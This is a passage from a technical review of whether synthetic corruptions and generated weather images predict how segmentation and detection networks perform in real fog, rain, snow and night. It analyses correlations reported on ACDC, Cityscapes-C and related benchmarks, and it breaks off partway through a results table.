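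Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models that have the same clean accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the harder one. β(acc₁) is the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would usually reach on the harder test. The estimate of β comes from a line fitted to 78 models trained without special measures for robustness.

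Suppose ordinary models with a clean accuracy of 80 usually score 68 on the harder test, and those with 90 usually score 80. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4.

The Pearson correlation between effective robustness under synthetic corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. Several models had become much better at handling corruptions but hardly improved on the new photographs.

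This result is for an average over many corruptions, and some individual corruptions did better. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors of performance on new datasets, although no corruption predicted well across all the natural tests. But training on either one gave models little effective robustness on those datasets, so a corruption that is useful for comparing models may not be useful for improving them.

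None of the natural test sets focused on weather. They included ImageNetV2, household objects in unusual positions, video frames, and photographs that one network had misclassified. The low correlation is a reason for caution about synthetic tests in general, but it doesn't show that artificial snow fails to predict performance in real snow.

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) found much higher correlations and argued that the choice of corruptions matters. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training on one helps with the other. For example, if training on noisy images raises a network's relative accuracy on noisy images by 20 points, and training on blurred images raises it by 5, then training on blur gives a quarter of the benefit. The overlap score is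 the average of this share and the equivalent share for training on noise and testing on blur, and it can't fall below zero.

Based on these scores, the corruptions fall into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial transformations such as rotation. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups. An average score over many corruptions therefore depends heavily on which groups they come from.

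Laugros and colleagues then built thousands of random corruption sets and compared results on them with results on five natural test sets. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural tests when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six. The best design, with three corruptions from each group, reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C, the original set of 15 corruptions by Hendrycks and Dietterich. That advantage is small for a test with 21 models, and it reversed on ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-C reached 0.857 and the new sets averaged 0.785.

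The two studies report correlations of 0.24 and 0.857 for similar corruptions and the same photographs. The main reason for the difference is probably that Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy, without comparing each model with others of the same clean accuracy. They acknowledge that drops are only comparable between models with similar clean accuracy, and state that their models meet this condition. That seems doubtful, because the models range from the small ResNet-18 to the very large ResNeXt-101.

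In the data from Taori and colleagues, the clean accuracy of ordinary models predicts their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so it also largely determines how much accuracy they lose between the two. If better models also lose less accuracy under corruptions, the two drops will be correlated even when resistance to noise has no effect on ImageNetV2 accuracy. Any comparison of raw scores can have the same problem, including the one on ACDC.

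### Twenty-six segmentation models on ACDC

Agnihotri and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far for driving scenes. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, scored them on corrupted Cityscapes validation images, and scored them again on ACDC. Their list contains 26 combinations of architecture and backbone:

| Architecture | Backbones | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | Six sizes of its own transformer | 6 |
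| Mask2Former | Two ResNets, three Swin transformers | 5 |
| UPerNet | Five sizes of InternImage | 5 |
| DeepLabV3 | Three ResNets | 3 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Three ResNets | 3 |
| PSPNet | Three ResNets | 3 |
| U-Net | Its own convolutional layers | 1 |

Agnihotri and colleagues used the 15 corruptions of Cityscapes-C only at severity 3 of 5, because they considered the lowest severity too weak and the highest too strong. They calculated Pearson correlations between the synthetic and real mIoU scores, first for the mean over all 15 corruptions and then for pairs of synthetic corruptions and real conditions that seemed to match.

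The first column of numbers below is theirs, and the other two follow from it.

| Synthetic test | ACDC test | Correlation | Shared variance | Correct order for two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

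Shared variance, the square of the correlation, is the fraction of the variance in models' ACDC scores explained by a straight-line fit to their synthetic scores. For the mean, it is 0.759² = 0.576, or about 58 percent.

The last column is the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one that does better on the synthetic test also does better on the real images. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. It is about three in four for the mean of all corruptions, but for the fog corruption and real fog it is only slightly better than the one in two expected from guessing.

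Agnihotri and colleagues also compared each model's worst result with its ACDC score. Their measure, GAM₃ (generalization ability measure at severity 3), is the lowest mIoU a model gets on any of the 15 corruptions. It correlated slightly more strongly with ACDC scores than the mean did. It also correlated very highly with the mean, and the team concluded that the two are interchangeable.

GAM₃ is a worst case only within this list, which contains no darkness or rain. Two of the list's five severities are stronger than the one in the test. The worst corruption can also differ from model to model and may be unrelated to weather.

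The choice of score made little difference. The correlations were between 0.782 and 0.858 with accuracy averaged over classes instead of mIoU, and between 0.688 and 0.767 with accuracy over all pixels.

### What Agnihotri and colleagues conclude

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude, with reservations, that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real-world conditions. They describe the correlation in mean performance as strong and say researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions. One caption limits the claim to relative analysis, which means comparing models with one another. They also say the corruptions are not reliable for every condition and call for better synthetic versions of fog and night.

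That last reservation is more serious than the general conclusion suggests. Finding out which model works best in fog or at night requires real images, because scores on the matching corruptions share only 12 percent of their variance with the real scores for fog and 7 percent for night. There is no result for rain.

The low figure for night is weak evidence about synthetic darkness, because the brightness corruption makes images brighter and so resembles overexposure more than night. The low-light corruption by Kar and colleagues would have been a fairer test, and Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add the set that includes it.

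The fog corruption predicted performance in real fog poorly. This is a more genuine failure because the corruption does imitate fog, though it doesn't account for distance. The frost corruption, which overlays photographs of ice crystals on the image, predicted performance in real fog much better. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect the models in similar ways.

Alternatively, frost may just be a harder test that separates robust models from fragile ones in any weather. The frost–fog pair also looks like it was noticed only after the results were in. Fifteen corruptions and four real conditions make 60 pairs, and some will have high correlations by chance.

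The same doubt applies to the 0.867 correlation for snow. Snow on the ground accounts for part of the difficulty in ACDC, where even networks trained on real snow confuse road with pavement. The snow corruption adds falling flakes but doesn't cover the ground, so it may predict performance in real snow because it measures robustness in general. Correlating scores on the snow corruption with scores in real fog, rain and darkness would test this. If those correlations were also close to 0.867, the result for snow would not be evidence that the corruption reproduces what makes real snow difficult.

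### What SemSegBench adds

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study by the same group at the University of Mannheim, offers a hint of this. It covers 76 trained segmentation models and 61 object detectors, and its appendix repeats the ACDC comparison. The group describes the snow corruption there as strongly correlated with performance on ACDC, without limiting this to ACDC's snow images. The correlations for brightness and fog are again weak.

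The repetition isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same table of Cityscapes models. The larger study does add a comparison between two ordinary datasets, using architectures trained once on Cityscapes and once on ADE20K, a collection of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. Clean scores on the two datasets correlated highly, but the worst-corruption scores had only a weak positive correlation.

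A model's rank under synthetic corruption therefore depends a good deal on which images the program corrupts. ACDC and Cityscapes both show central European streets and use the same 19 classes, which probably helps scores on corrupted Cityscapes images predict scores on ACDC. The 0.759 may not hold for a car maker that tests on American streets or with different classes.

The study also found that models with transformer backbones withstand corruptions considerably better than convolutional ones. This difference may make the correlation on ACDC misleadingly high.

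### Whether good models simply do well on everything

The 26 models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). Better models tend to score higher on most tests, so scores on corrupted images and on ACDC might correlate only because both reflect how well a model does on clean images. In that case, the synthetic test would give a developer no information beyond the ordinary Cityscapes score.

Partial correlation measures the agreement that remains after removing the influence of a third quantity. With S for the synthetic score, A for the ACDC score and C for the clean score, it is:

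r(S,A | C) = (r(S,A) − r(S,C)·r(A,C)) / √((1 − r(S,C)²)·(1 − r(A,C)²))

Agnihotri and colleagues report r(S,A) as 0.759 but not the other two correlations, so calculating the partial correlation requires assuming values for them. If clean mIoU correlates at 0.8 with the synthetic score and at 0.7 with the ACDC score, the numerator is 0.759 − 0.56 = 0.199 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.428. The partial correlation is then about 0.46.

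Under these assumptions, the clean score alone accounts for 49 percent of the variance on ACDC, and adding the synthetic score raises this to 60 percent. The synthetic test would still be worth running, but most of its apparent predictive power would come from information developers already have in the clean score.

The result is sensitive to the assumed values:

| Clean with synthetic (assumed) | Clean with ACDC (assumed) | Partial correlation |
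|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

In the first row the synthetic test is almost worthless, and in the last it loses hardly anything.

Some indirect evidence supports the lower rows. Michaelis and colleagues found that brightness and fog corruptions harm detectors less than the large changes in pixel values would suggest. If that is also true of segmentation models at severity 3, scores on images with these corruptions should be close to clean scores. But they correlate at only 0.270 with scores on real night images and 0.349 with scores on real fog images. Clean scores are then probably weak predictors too, at least in those two conditions, and separate tests have found that they predict night performance poorly.

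Clean accuracy seems unlikely to explain most of the 0.759, and earlier results on ACDC also support this. HRNet beat DeepLabv2 on Cityscapes but not on ACDC, and SETR and Segmenter did far better on ACDC than ResNet models with similar clean scores. The group could settle the question with a few minutes' calculation, using scores it already has.

### How much 26 related models can show

The correlation could come mostly from the difference between two generations of models, and this common cause is harder to rule out. Of the 26 models, 14 use backbones from 2021 or later, and the other 12 use ResNets or U-Net's older design. De Jorge and colleagues found that newer networks lose less performance on ACDC, and the Mannheim group found that transformers lose less under corruptions.

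Suppose the newer models average 18 points more than the older ones on both tests, and within each generation the two scores are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. With equal numbers of old and new models, each generation's average is 9 points from the overall average, so the overall correlation is 9²/(9² + 5²), or 0.76. The synthetic test would then show correctly that SegFormer, a newer model, is better than DeepLabV3, an older one, but it would be useless for choosing between two versions of SegFormer.

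These numbers are invented, and the two sets of scores may well agree within each generation. But developers usually choose among current models, so the correlation within the newer group would be more useful to them than the one across all 26. It is probably lower, even if the relation between the scores is the same everywhere. If the synthetic scores of the current models are half as spread out as those of all 26, and the scatter around the fitted line stays the same, a correlation of 0.759 falls to about 0.50.

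Models from one family also make the result look more certain than it is. A standard way to find a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert the two limits back to correlations. For r = 0.759 and 26 models, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89. For fog with fog it runs from −0.04 to 0.65, so even the existence of a positive relation is uncertain there.

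But the formula assumes 26 independent models. The six SegFormer versions differ mainly in size, and the five InternImage versions do too. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested some combinations at two crop sizes, which adds near-duplicates to their plots. If the set is only as informative as ten independent models, the interval for the mean widens to between 0.25 and 0.94. At 0.25, the synthetic scores would share only about 6 percent of their variance with the real ones.

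The models were also trained similarly, on ordinary Cityscapes images, with no special preparation for the test. If developers train models on noise and blur to raise their synthetic scores, those scores may no longer predict scores on ACDC. Taori and colleagues included 86 models with measures meant to improve robustness, some of them trained on altered images, which may be another reason they found so little agreement.

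### Ranking models and predicting the size of a drop

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show how much lower a model scores in real weather than on synthetic corruptions. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 on corrupted images and 45, 30 and 15 on ACDC. The correlation is 1, but the ACDC scores are lower by 15, 20 and 25 points.

A line fitted to the three models would correct this, but fitting it requires the real ACDC scores that the proxy is supposed to replace. When the correlation r is below 1, the fitted line also has a typical error of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the real scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a correlation of 0.759 leaves a typical error of 6.5 points, and a correlation of 0.349 leaves 9.4. Predicting fog performance from the fog corruption is therefore hardly better than giving every model the average score, which has a typical error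 of 10 points.

Spearman's correlation compares rankings more directly than Pearson's. It replaces each score with its rank, so one very weak model can't distort the result. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, uses it to find corruptions under which models rank similarly. Agnihotri and colleagues report only Pearson correlations, although their claim is about comparing models.

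A ranking of models at severity 3 also may not hold at severity 1 or 5. One model may stay accurate in light haze but fail in thick fog, while another loses accuracy gradually. Agnihotri and colleagues say that other severities still need to be tested.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that software settings define the severity levels of synthetic corruptions, so there is also no natural way to decide which level corresponds to ACDC.

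*CrowdCC* ties severity to real weather by comparing synthetic rain and snow with labelled photographs of real rain and snow, using two measures of image appearance for each type of weather. Every severity has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on these measures, which rules out effects that are far too weak or too strong. According to the paper, this check covers only appearance, not whether models rank in the same order on real weather. The snow corruption in the ACDC comparison illustrates the difference, since it had the highest correlation despite looking quite unlike real snow to a person.

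### Object detectors

No comparable correlation study seems to exist for object detectors. Michaelis and colleagues came closest. They tested on BDD100K's rainy, snowy and night images as well as their own synthetic ones, but they used only one type of detector, so their results can't show whether the two kinds of test rank different detectors in the same order.

DetecBench, the detection half of the Mannheim group's larger study, tested 61 object detectors on synthetically corrupted COCO images but not on images of real weather. The detectors' scores on the usual 2D corruptions correlated strongly with their scores on the depth-aware corruptions by Kar and colleagues. The group suggests that researchers who only want to compare detectors can skip the depth-aware set, which takes much longer to compute.

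However, the detectors failed almost completely on a few of the depth-aware corruptions, including fog. On most other corruptions, their scores were lower than on clean images but still reasonable. Two synthetic tests can therefore produce closely matching average rankings but differ greatly in how much a given condition lowers scores. Their agreement also can't show that either test predicts performance in real fog.

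Clean accuracy may be a bigger problem for detectors than for segmentation models. DetecBench found a strong correlation between clean scores and worst-corruption scores. On real images, Mahin and colleagues' results for five detectors give a correlation of about 0.98 between mAP50 on clear BDD100K images and mAP50 on ACDC's night images. Much of that correlation is due to DETR, which scored far lower than the others on both datasets. Without DETR, the correlation is about 0.80, based on only four detectors.

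Running those five detectors on synthetic corruptions wouldn't be enough to show whether these scores predict scores on ACDC. With five models, even a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.99.

A better test would be to run DetecBench's 61 detectors on ACDC. They were trained on COCO, whose classes include people, cars, buses and trucks, and the extended ACDC provides boxes for these objects. The detectors would need no further training, and their existing clean and corrupted COCO scores would allow a partial correlation. Both the weather and the change from everyday photographs to Swiss streets would affect the ACDC scores, so the study should also use ACDC's labelled normal-condition images as a baseline.

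## Whether rendered or generated weather predicts real scores better

The standard fog corruption ignores distance, and none of the standard corruptions makes a street dark or wet. Other programs imitate weather more closely. A fog simulator calculates how much light reaches the camera from each point in the scene, and an image generator can draw a street in snow or darkness. If the standard corruptions predict poorly because they imitate weather poorly, scores on these images should better predict the ranking on real ones.

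In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?* (2024), Loiseau, Vu and colleagues tested this with 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes. They scored each network on generated images and on ACDC's real fog, rain, snow and night images. They also measured how well ordinary Cityscapes scores predict scores on ACDC, which Agnihotri and colleagues did not do.

### How a generator produces images with known labels

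Loiseau and colleagues start with the labels and generate images to match them, whereas photographs are normally labelled after they are taken.

Their generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that makes images from text. It starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written prompt. A prompt can ask for a snowy street but can't fix where the pavement ends. For that they added ControlNet, a second network that reads a mask, meaning a map of the class of every pixel, and steers the drawing to follow it. The procedure has five steps:

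1. ControlNet trains on Cityscapes images, their hand-drawn masks and automatic captions. It learns to make Stable Diffusion reproduce each image from its mask and caption. Stable Diffusion itself stays unchanged, so it keeps what it already knows about snow and darkness.
2. The team takes a mask from the Cityscapes validation set, along with a caption of the matching photograph.
3. They add a few words to the caption, such as "in snow".
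4. The generator draws a new image in 25 steps, following both the mask and the prompt.
5. Each segmentation network labels the drawn image, and its mIoU is calculated against the mask from step 2.

Producing an image takes about four seconds on an ordinary graphics card, so 500 take a little over half an hour. Labelling 500 ACDC images by hand would take about 1,650 hours.

ControlNet never trains on real driving images of bad weather, but Stable Diffusion's training images almost certainly include snowy and dark streets, so the method still depends on real photos of these conditions.

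### How well each kind of image predicts real scores

The table gives the Pearson correlation between the 40 networks' mIoU on each kind of test image and their mIoU on the real ACDC images.

| Test images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Cityscapes | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Standard fog corruption | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | 0.82 | – | – | – |
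| Image-translation network (TSIT) | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

In fog, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 predict real scores no better than the untouched Cityscapes photographs do, so a developer who already has clean scores would learn little from them. At night, clean scores predict real scores poorly, with less than half the correlation of the generated images. In rain and snow, the gap between the two is larger than in fog but smaller than at night.

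TSIT, which redraws a clear photograph in another kind of weather, predicts real scores almost as well as Stable Diffusion, but it had to train on real adverse images. With 40 networks, differences of a few hundredths between the generators' correlations mean little. Even if the networks were independent, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.85 would run from 0.73 to 0.92. The generators' advantage over clean scores at night is much too large to put down to sampling error, since the interval for the clean scores' correlation of 0.39 ends at 0.63.

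These figures also limit how much of the agreement can come from clean accuracy. At night, the clean score explains 0.39², or 15 percent, of the variance in the real scores, and the generated score explains 0.85², or 72 percent. A prediction that uses both must explain at least 72 percent. The generated score therefore accounts for at least 57 of the 85 points that the clean score leaves unexplained. This sets a minimum for the partial correlation between the synthetic score S and the ACDC score A, given the clean score C:

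r(S,A | C) ≥ √((r(S,A)² − r(A,C)²) / (1 − r(A,C)²))

This holds whenever the synthetic score predicts real scores better than the clean score does, whatever the correlation between the two. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the partial correlation is at least 0.82 at night, 0.78 in snow and 0.75 in rain. In fog, it is at least 0.68 for SDXL and 0.40 for the simulator, but it isn't guaranteed to be above zero for Stable Diffusion 1.5. So in rain, in snow and at night, scores on the generated images clearly capture something that clean scores don't.

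### Why the two fog results aren't comparable

The fog simulator's correlation of 0.82 is much higher than the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for the standard fog corruption, but the two figures come from different sets of networks. Only 12 designs appear in both: six sizes of SegFormer and three versions each of DeepLabV3+ and PSPNet.

The appendix to the paper by Loiseau and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because it also tests the standard fog corruption on their 40 networks and finds a correlation of 0.70. About three quarters of the gap between 0.349 and 0.82 therefore remains when both studies use the same kind of fog. The severity of the corruption may differ between the studies, but the main reason is probably the choice of networks. Loiseau and colleagues included many older and smaller networks, and a wider range of quality usually raises a correlation.

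The improvement attributable to better fog is from 0.70 to 0.82, or to 0.89 with SDXL. The intervals for 0.70 and 0.82 overlap, but the difference is more certain than they indicate because both figures come from the same networks. More tellingly, adding the standard corruption's flat fog to clean images made them a worse guide to real fog, lowering the figure from 0.78 to 0.70.

The likely reason is that real fog obscures objects more the farther away they are. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, 74 percent of the light from a car 10 m away reaches the camera, but only 5 percent of the light from a building 100 m away. A flat haze that lets 40 percent through at every distance makes the car too faint and the building far too clear. A network may also cope with flat haze easily, because a single contrast adjustment would restore the whole image. Real fog leaves the foreground nearly intact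 but hides most of the background, so the network has to infer distant objects from the little light that reaches the camera.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the standard corruption also adds cloud-like textures that the simulator doesn't. The depth-aware fog by Kar and colleagues would suit a cleaner test, because they set its five severities to match the standard fog in how much the images differ on average from the clean ones. Running the 40 networks on both versions would show more directly what depth contributes. The test could use images without measured depth, because Kar and colleagues found, in a test of three depth-based corruptions, that errors on images made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with errors on images made with true depth.

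SDXL has the highest correlation in fog even though it receives no depth map. It may have learned from photographs that fog thickens with distance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* points out that a simulator still has one practical advantage, which is that its fog can vary continuously with visibility. The prompt "in fog" doesn't specify whether a driver could see 50 m or 500 m.

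### Old networks, new networks and absolute scores

The partial correlations rule out clean accuracy as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out the difference between generations of networks. Of the 40 networks, 25 are older convolutional designs and 15 are transformers or ConvNeXts, including eight versions of SegFormer.

Loiseau and colleagues give real night scores for seven networks. The four older ones score between 12 and 17, and the three transformers score 31, 37 and 40. Labeling each transformer 1 and each older network 0, without using any test images, would give a correlation of 0.96 with these scores. The correlation would be lower across all 40 networks, because these seven are a selection. Still, a night correlation of 0.85 could largely reflect the transformers' advantage in the dark, which developers now know about without a test.

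The generated images also don't show how well a network will do in real weather. Loiseau and colleagues give these mIoU scores for snow:

| Network | Clean Cityscapes | Generated snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 46.5 | 61.7 |

Scores on the generated images rank all four networks correctly, which the clean scores don't. But they are 15 points too low for SETR and only 2 too low for MobileNet. SegFormer leads DeepLab by 12 points in real snow but by only 3 in generated snow. The generated scores would therefore mislead someone deciding whether the better network is worth the extra computation.

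The differences shrink even more at night. Segmenter scores 3.4 times as high as Semantic-FPN on the real images, but at most about 1.6 times as high on the generated ones.

The correlations for single classes vary more than the overall ones. For cars, they are between 0.71 and 0.78 in all four conditions. For people, they range from 0.52 in rain to 0.72 at night, and for riders they are only 0.27 in fog and 0.31 in snow. Riders are rare, so their scores are noisy in both the synthetic and the real data. The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide for a developer who cares most about cyclists and motorcyclists.

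Sample size is a smaller problem. Loiseau and colleagues found that the correlations stabilize at about 500 images, the number of masks in the Cityscapes validation set.

### Pictures that don't match their masks

A mask is a correct label only where the generated image matches it. If the mask marks a fence and the generator draws a wall, a network that labels it a wall is marked wrong. Such errors lower the scores of good networks most. Suppose the generator gets a fifth of the pixels wrong and no network matches the mask there. A network that would otherwise label 90 percent of pixels correctly then scores 72 percent, and one that would label 50 percent correctly scores 40. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. This may be one reason why the differences between networks in snow are too small.

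Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, found that the method of Loiseau and colleagues changes the layout of the street. They attribute this to the method's inputs, a mask and a sentence, which leave much of the scene unspecified. They also checked whether the weather in the images had changed, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. For 29 percent of the night images and 23 percent of the snow images, the intended weather scored no higher than the original description.

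Once snow covers a kerb, the image no longer shows where the road ends, but the mask still does. No generator can solve this by following the mask more closely. Loiseau and colleagues defend these labels by noting that ACDC's annotators also used clear images to label what lay under the snow. However, ACDC marks such areas as invalid, and the generated set does not mark them.

Generating an image may lower scores even without adding weather. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 512-by-512-pixel images, which leaves distant objects with fewer pixels than in the original photographs. Yin and colleagues measured this kind of effect for their own method, which edits real photographs, by running photographs through it without making any edits. Across 13 networks, the average mIoU on Pascal VOC photographs fell from 84.4 to 83.2 after this step alone, and to 79.6 when the edit added weather. A set of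 generated clear-weather streets would make it possible to correct the Cityscapes test for this effect in the same way.

How realistic images look is a poor guide to how well scores on them predict real scores. Loiseau and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Measured against ACDC's real night images, TSIT's night images had an FID of 254, worse than the 237 of untouched daytime photographs. But scores on TSIT's images predicted real night scores far better, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.39 for the daytime photographs. In fog, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a better FID than the simulator (163 compared with 183) but a slightly lower correlation.

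The organizers of a 2024 robustness contest seem to have only partly trusted generated images. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) lists 656 street scenes to which a generative model added unexpected objects, as well as images with artificial raindrops or lens flare. For fog, rain, snow and night, the contest used real ACDC images.

### Setting confidence with generated images

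Generated images can also help correct a network's confidence. De Jorge and colleagues found that temperature scaling tuned on clear Cityscapes images leaves networks badly calibrated on ACDC. Loiseau and colleagues instead tuned it on generated images of each condition. Calibration on the real images improved for 92.5 percent of the 40 networks in fog, 100 percent in rain, 95 percent in snow and 90 percent at night.

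These percentages count any improvement, however small. Tuning on real adverse images still worked better overall, even though the generated images had an advantage: the team tuned a separate temperature for each class on them, but only a single temperature on the real images.

Generated images don't have to show the right weather to improve calibration. The team asked ChatGPT for cities and kinds of weather from around the world and generated 64 images for each of its 28 suggestions, such as Cairo and sandstorms. Tuning on this mixture improved calibration in all four conditions for every network tested, and leaving out the rain images made no difference to the success rate in rain. The networks may be overconfident on any unfamiliar street, in which case lowering their confidence helps in most kinds of weather. Calibration is therefore an easier use of generated images than ranking, where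 the choice of image mattered a great deal.

### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Newer generators follow the original scene more closely, but their developers haven't tested whether scores on their images rank networks correctly in real weather.

Yin and colleagues' method edits a real photograph, so it preserves more of the street. For every condition, CLIP detected the intended weather in at least 96 percent of their images. They note that diffusion models still have trouble changing brightness, and an older set of images scored better on FID for night scenes.

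They also remove pixels that don't seem to match their labels. They run a segmentation network trained on real images and drop pixels where its error is more than double or less than half the usual value for the pixel's class. This could remove part of what the test should measure, since a building nearly hidden by fog also produces a large error. The result also depends on the filtering network and may favour networks that resemble it.

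Other recent systems produce video. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) presents night and heavy-rain versions of driving scenes as material for testing automated vehicles. It checks them by comparing the 3D boxes that a detector finds in the generated and real versions of a scene, using a loose overlap threshold of 20 percent, which shows roughly whether vehicles are still in the right place.

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, turn clear driving videos into foggy, rainy or snowy ones and warn that any change to lanes or vehicles would invalidate the original labels. Rewarding the generator for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place raised the average overlap between these objects' masks in the original and translated videos from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from weather hiding objects rather than the generator moving them, but 0.69 is low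 for a test set that reuses the original labels. Their other measures cover realism, smoothness, agreement with the prompt and how much of the scene's structure survives.

In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one 3D detector on the nuScenes validation frames and on versions of them regenerated by AutoAWG with the same labels. The detector's mAP fell from 35.5 to 33.8 overall and from 34.4 to 29.3 in the rainy group. With MagicDrive-V2, another generator, the overall figure was 18.2, so AutoAWG keeps objects in place much better. Because the test used only one detector, it can't show whether generated rain would rank detectors correctly. ACDC also wouldn't be an independent reference for AutoAWG, because the generator learned to generate weather from ACDC images.

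## Whether gains from training on synthetic weather carry over to real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation between synthetic and ACDC scores in networks trained on ordinary images. The correlation may not hold for networks trained on synthetic weather, so a developer who raises a network's synthetic score through such training can't assume it will do better in real weather.

Synthetic fog can rank ordinary networks in the same order as real fog and still overstate how much a training method helps. Suppose a team trains the weakest of these networks on images with the uniform haze of the fog corruption. The network learns to undo the haze with a single contrast adjustment, and its synthetic score rises from 30 to 55. Its score in real fog stays the same, because real fog thickens with distance and the adjustment doesn't work there.

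To test directly whether synthetic weather data helps in real weather, researchers must train one version of a network with it and one without, then compare the two on real recordings.

### Synthetic fog compared with real fog images

Sakaridis and colleagues used ACDC to test several networks that earlier projects had trained for fog or darkness. SFSU was trained on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to Cityscapes images using the optical model and each pixel's distance. CMAda was trained on a refined version of Foggy Cityscapes and on real, unlabelled images from Foggy Zurich. DMAda was trained on Dai and Van Gool's night-time collection.

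| Network | Weather in training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | None (Cityscapes) | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| SFSU | Synthetic fog | 45.6 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
| CMAda | Synthetic and real fog | 51.2 | 32.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| DMAda | Real night | 50.7 | 32.7 | 54.9 | 48.9 |

In real fog, SFSU scored 0.8 points lower than a RefineNet with no fog training, and CMAda scored 4.8 points higher. By comparison, training RefineNet on ACDC's labelled fog images raised its fog score by 17.2 points, to 63.6.

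The comparison isolates the effect of training data only if all the networks share RefineNet's architecture. ACDC's table of scores lists the training data for SFSU and CMAda but not their architecture, so a difference in architecture could explain some of the gap.

CMAda's gain may also have little to do with fog, since DMAda, which adapts to darkness instead, scored 50.7 in fog, only half a point below CMAda. Real images may help because they come from other cameras and streets, while synthetic fog only alters Cityscapes images. But real images don't guarantee a gain. MGCDA, which adapted from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich, scored 45.9 in fog, slightly below RefineNet.

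### Three ways to alter the training images

ACDC's comparison doesn't include scores on synthetic fog, so it can't show whether SFSU had improved on it. Three other studies of camera images give results on both synthetic and real weather.

Michaelis and colleagues stylized training images by replacing each image's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. This leaves most outlines in place and is meant to make a detector rely less on texture. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on stylized images alone, and on both together. They used Cityscapes images to train detectors for the test on Cityscapes-C, and BDD100K images for the tests in real rain, in real snow and at night. Stylizing doesn't imitate any of the 15 corruptions in Cityscapes-C, so those corruptions are still unfamiliar to the detectors.

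Tremblay and colleagues rendered rain from a physical simulation of falling drops and the haze they cause. In another version, an image-translation network trained on real, unlabelled rainy images from nuScenes first made the road look wet and the sky dark. They fine-tuned the detector YOLOv2 and the segmentation network PSPNet, then tested them on synthetic rain and on real nuScenes rain.

Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, used an image generator that edits a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "Add dense fog to the image." They trained detectors on a set of clear daytime BDD100K images, half of them replaced with edited ones, and tested the detectors on 250 real ACDC images per condition. They also applied the method to images from the CARLA driving simulator, but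 tested those detectors on the simulator's own fog, rain and night, so only the ACDC tests show whether the gains carry over to real weather.

The table gives the change in score, in points, compared with the same model trained without the altered images.

| Altered training images | Model | Synthetic test | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow | Real night | Real clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
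| Stylized only | Faster R-CNN | +2.5 | – | −6.6 | −4.9 | −4.7 | −6.9 |
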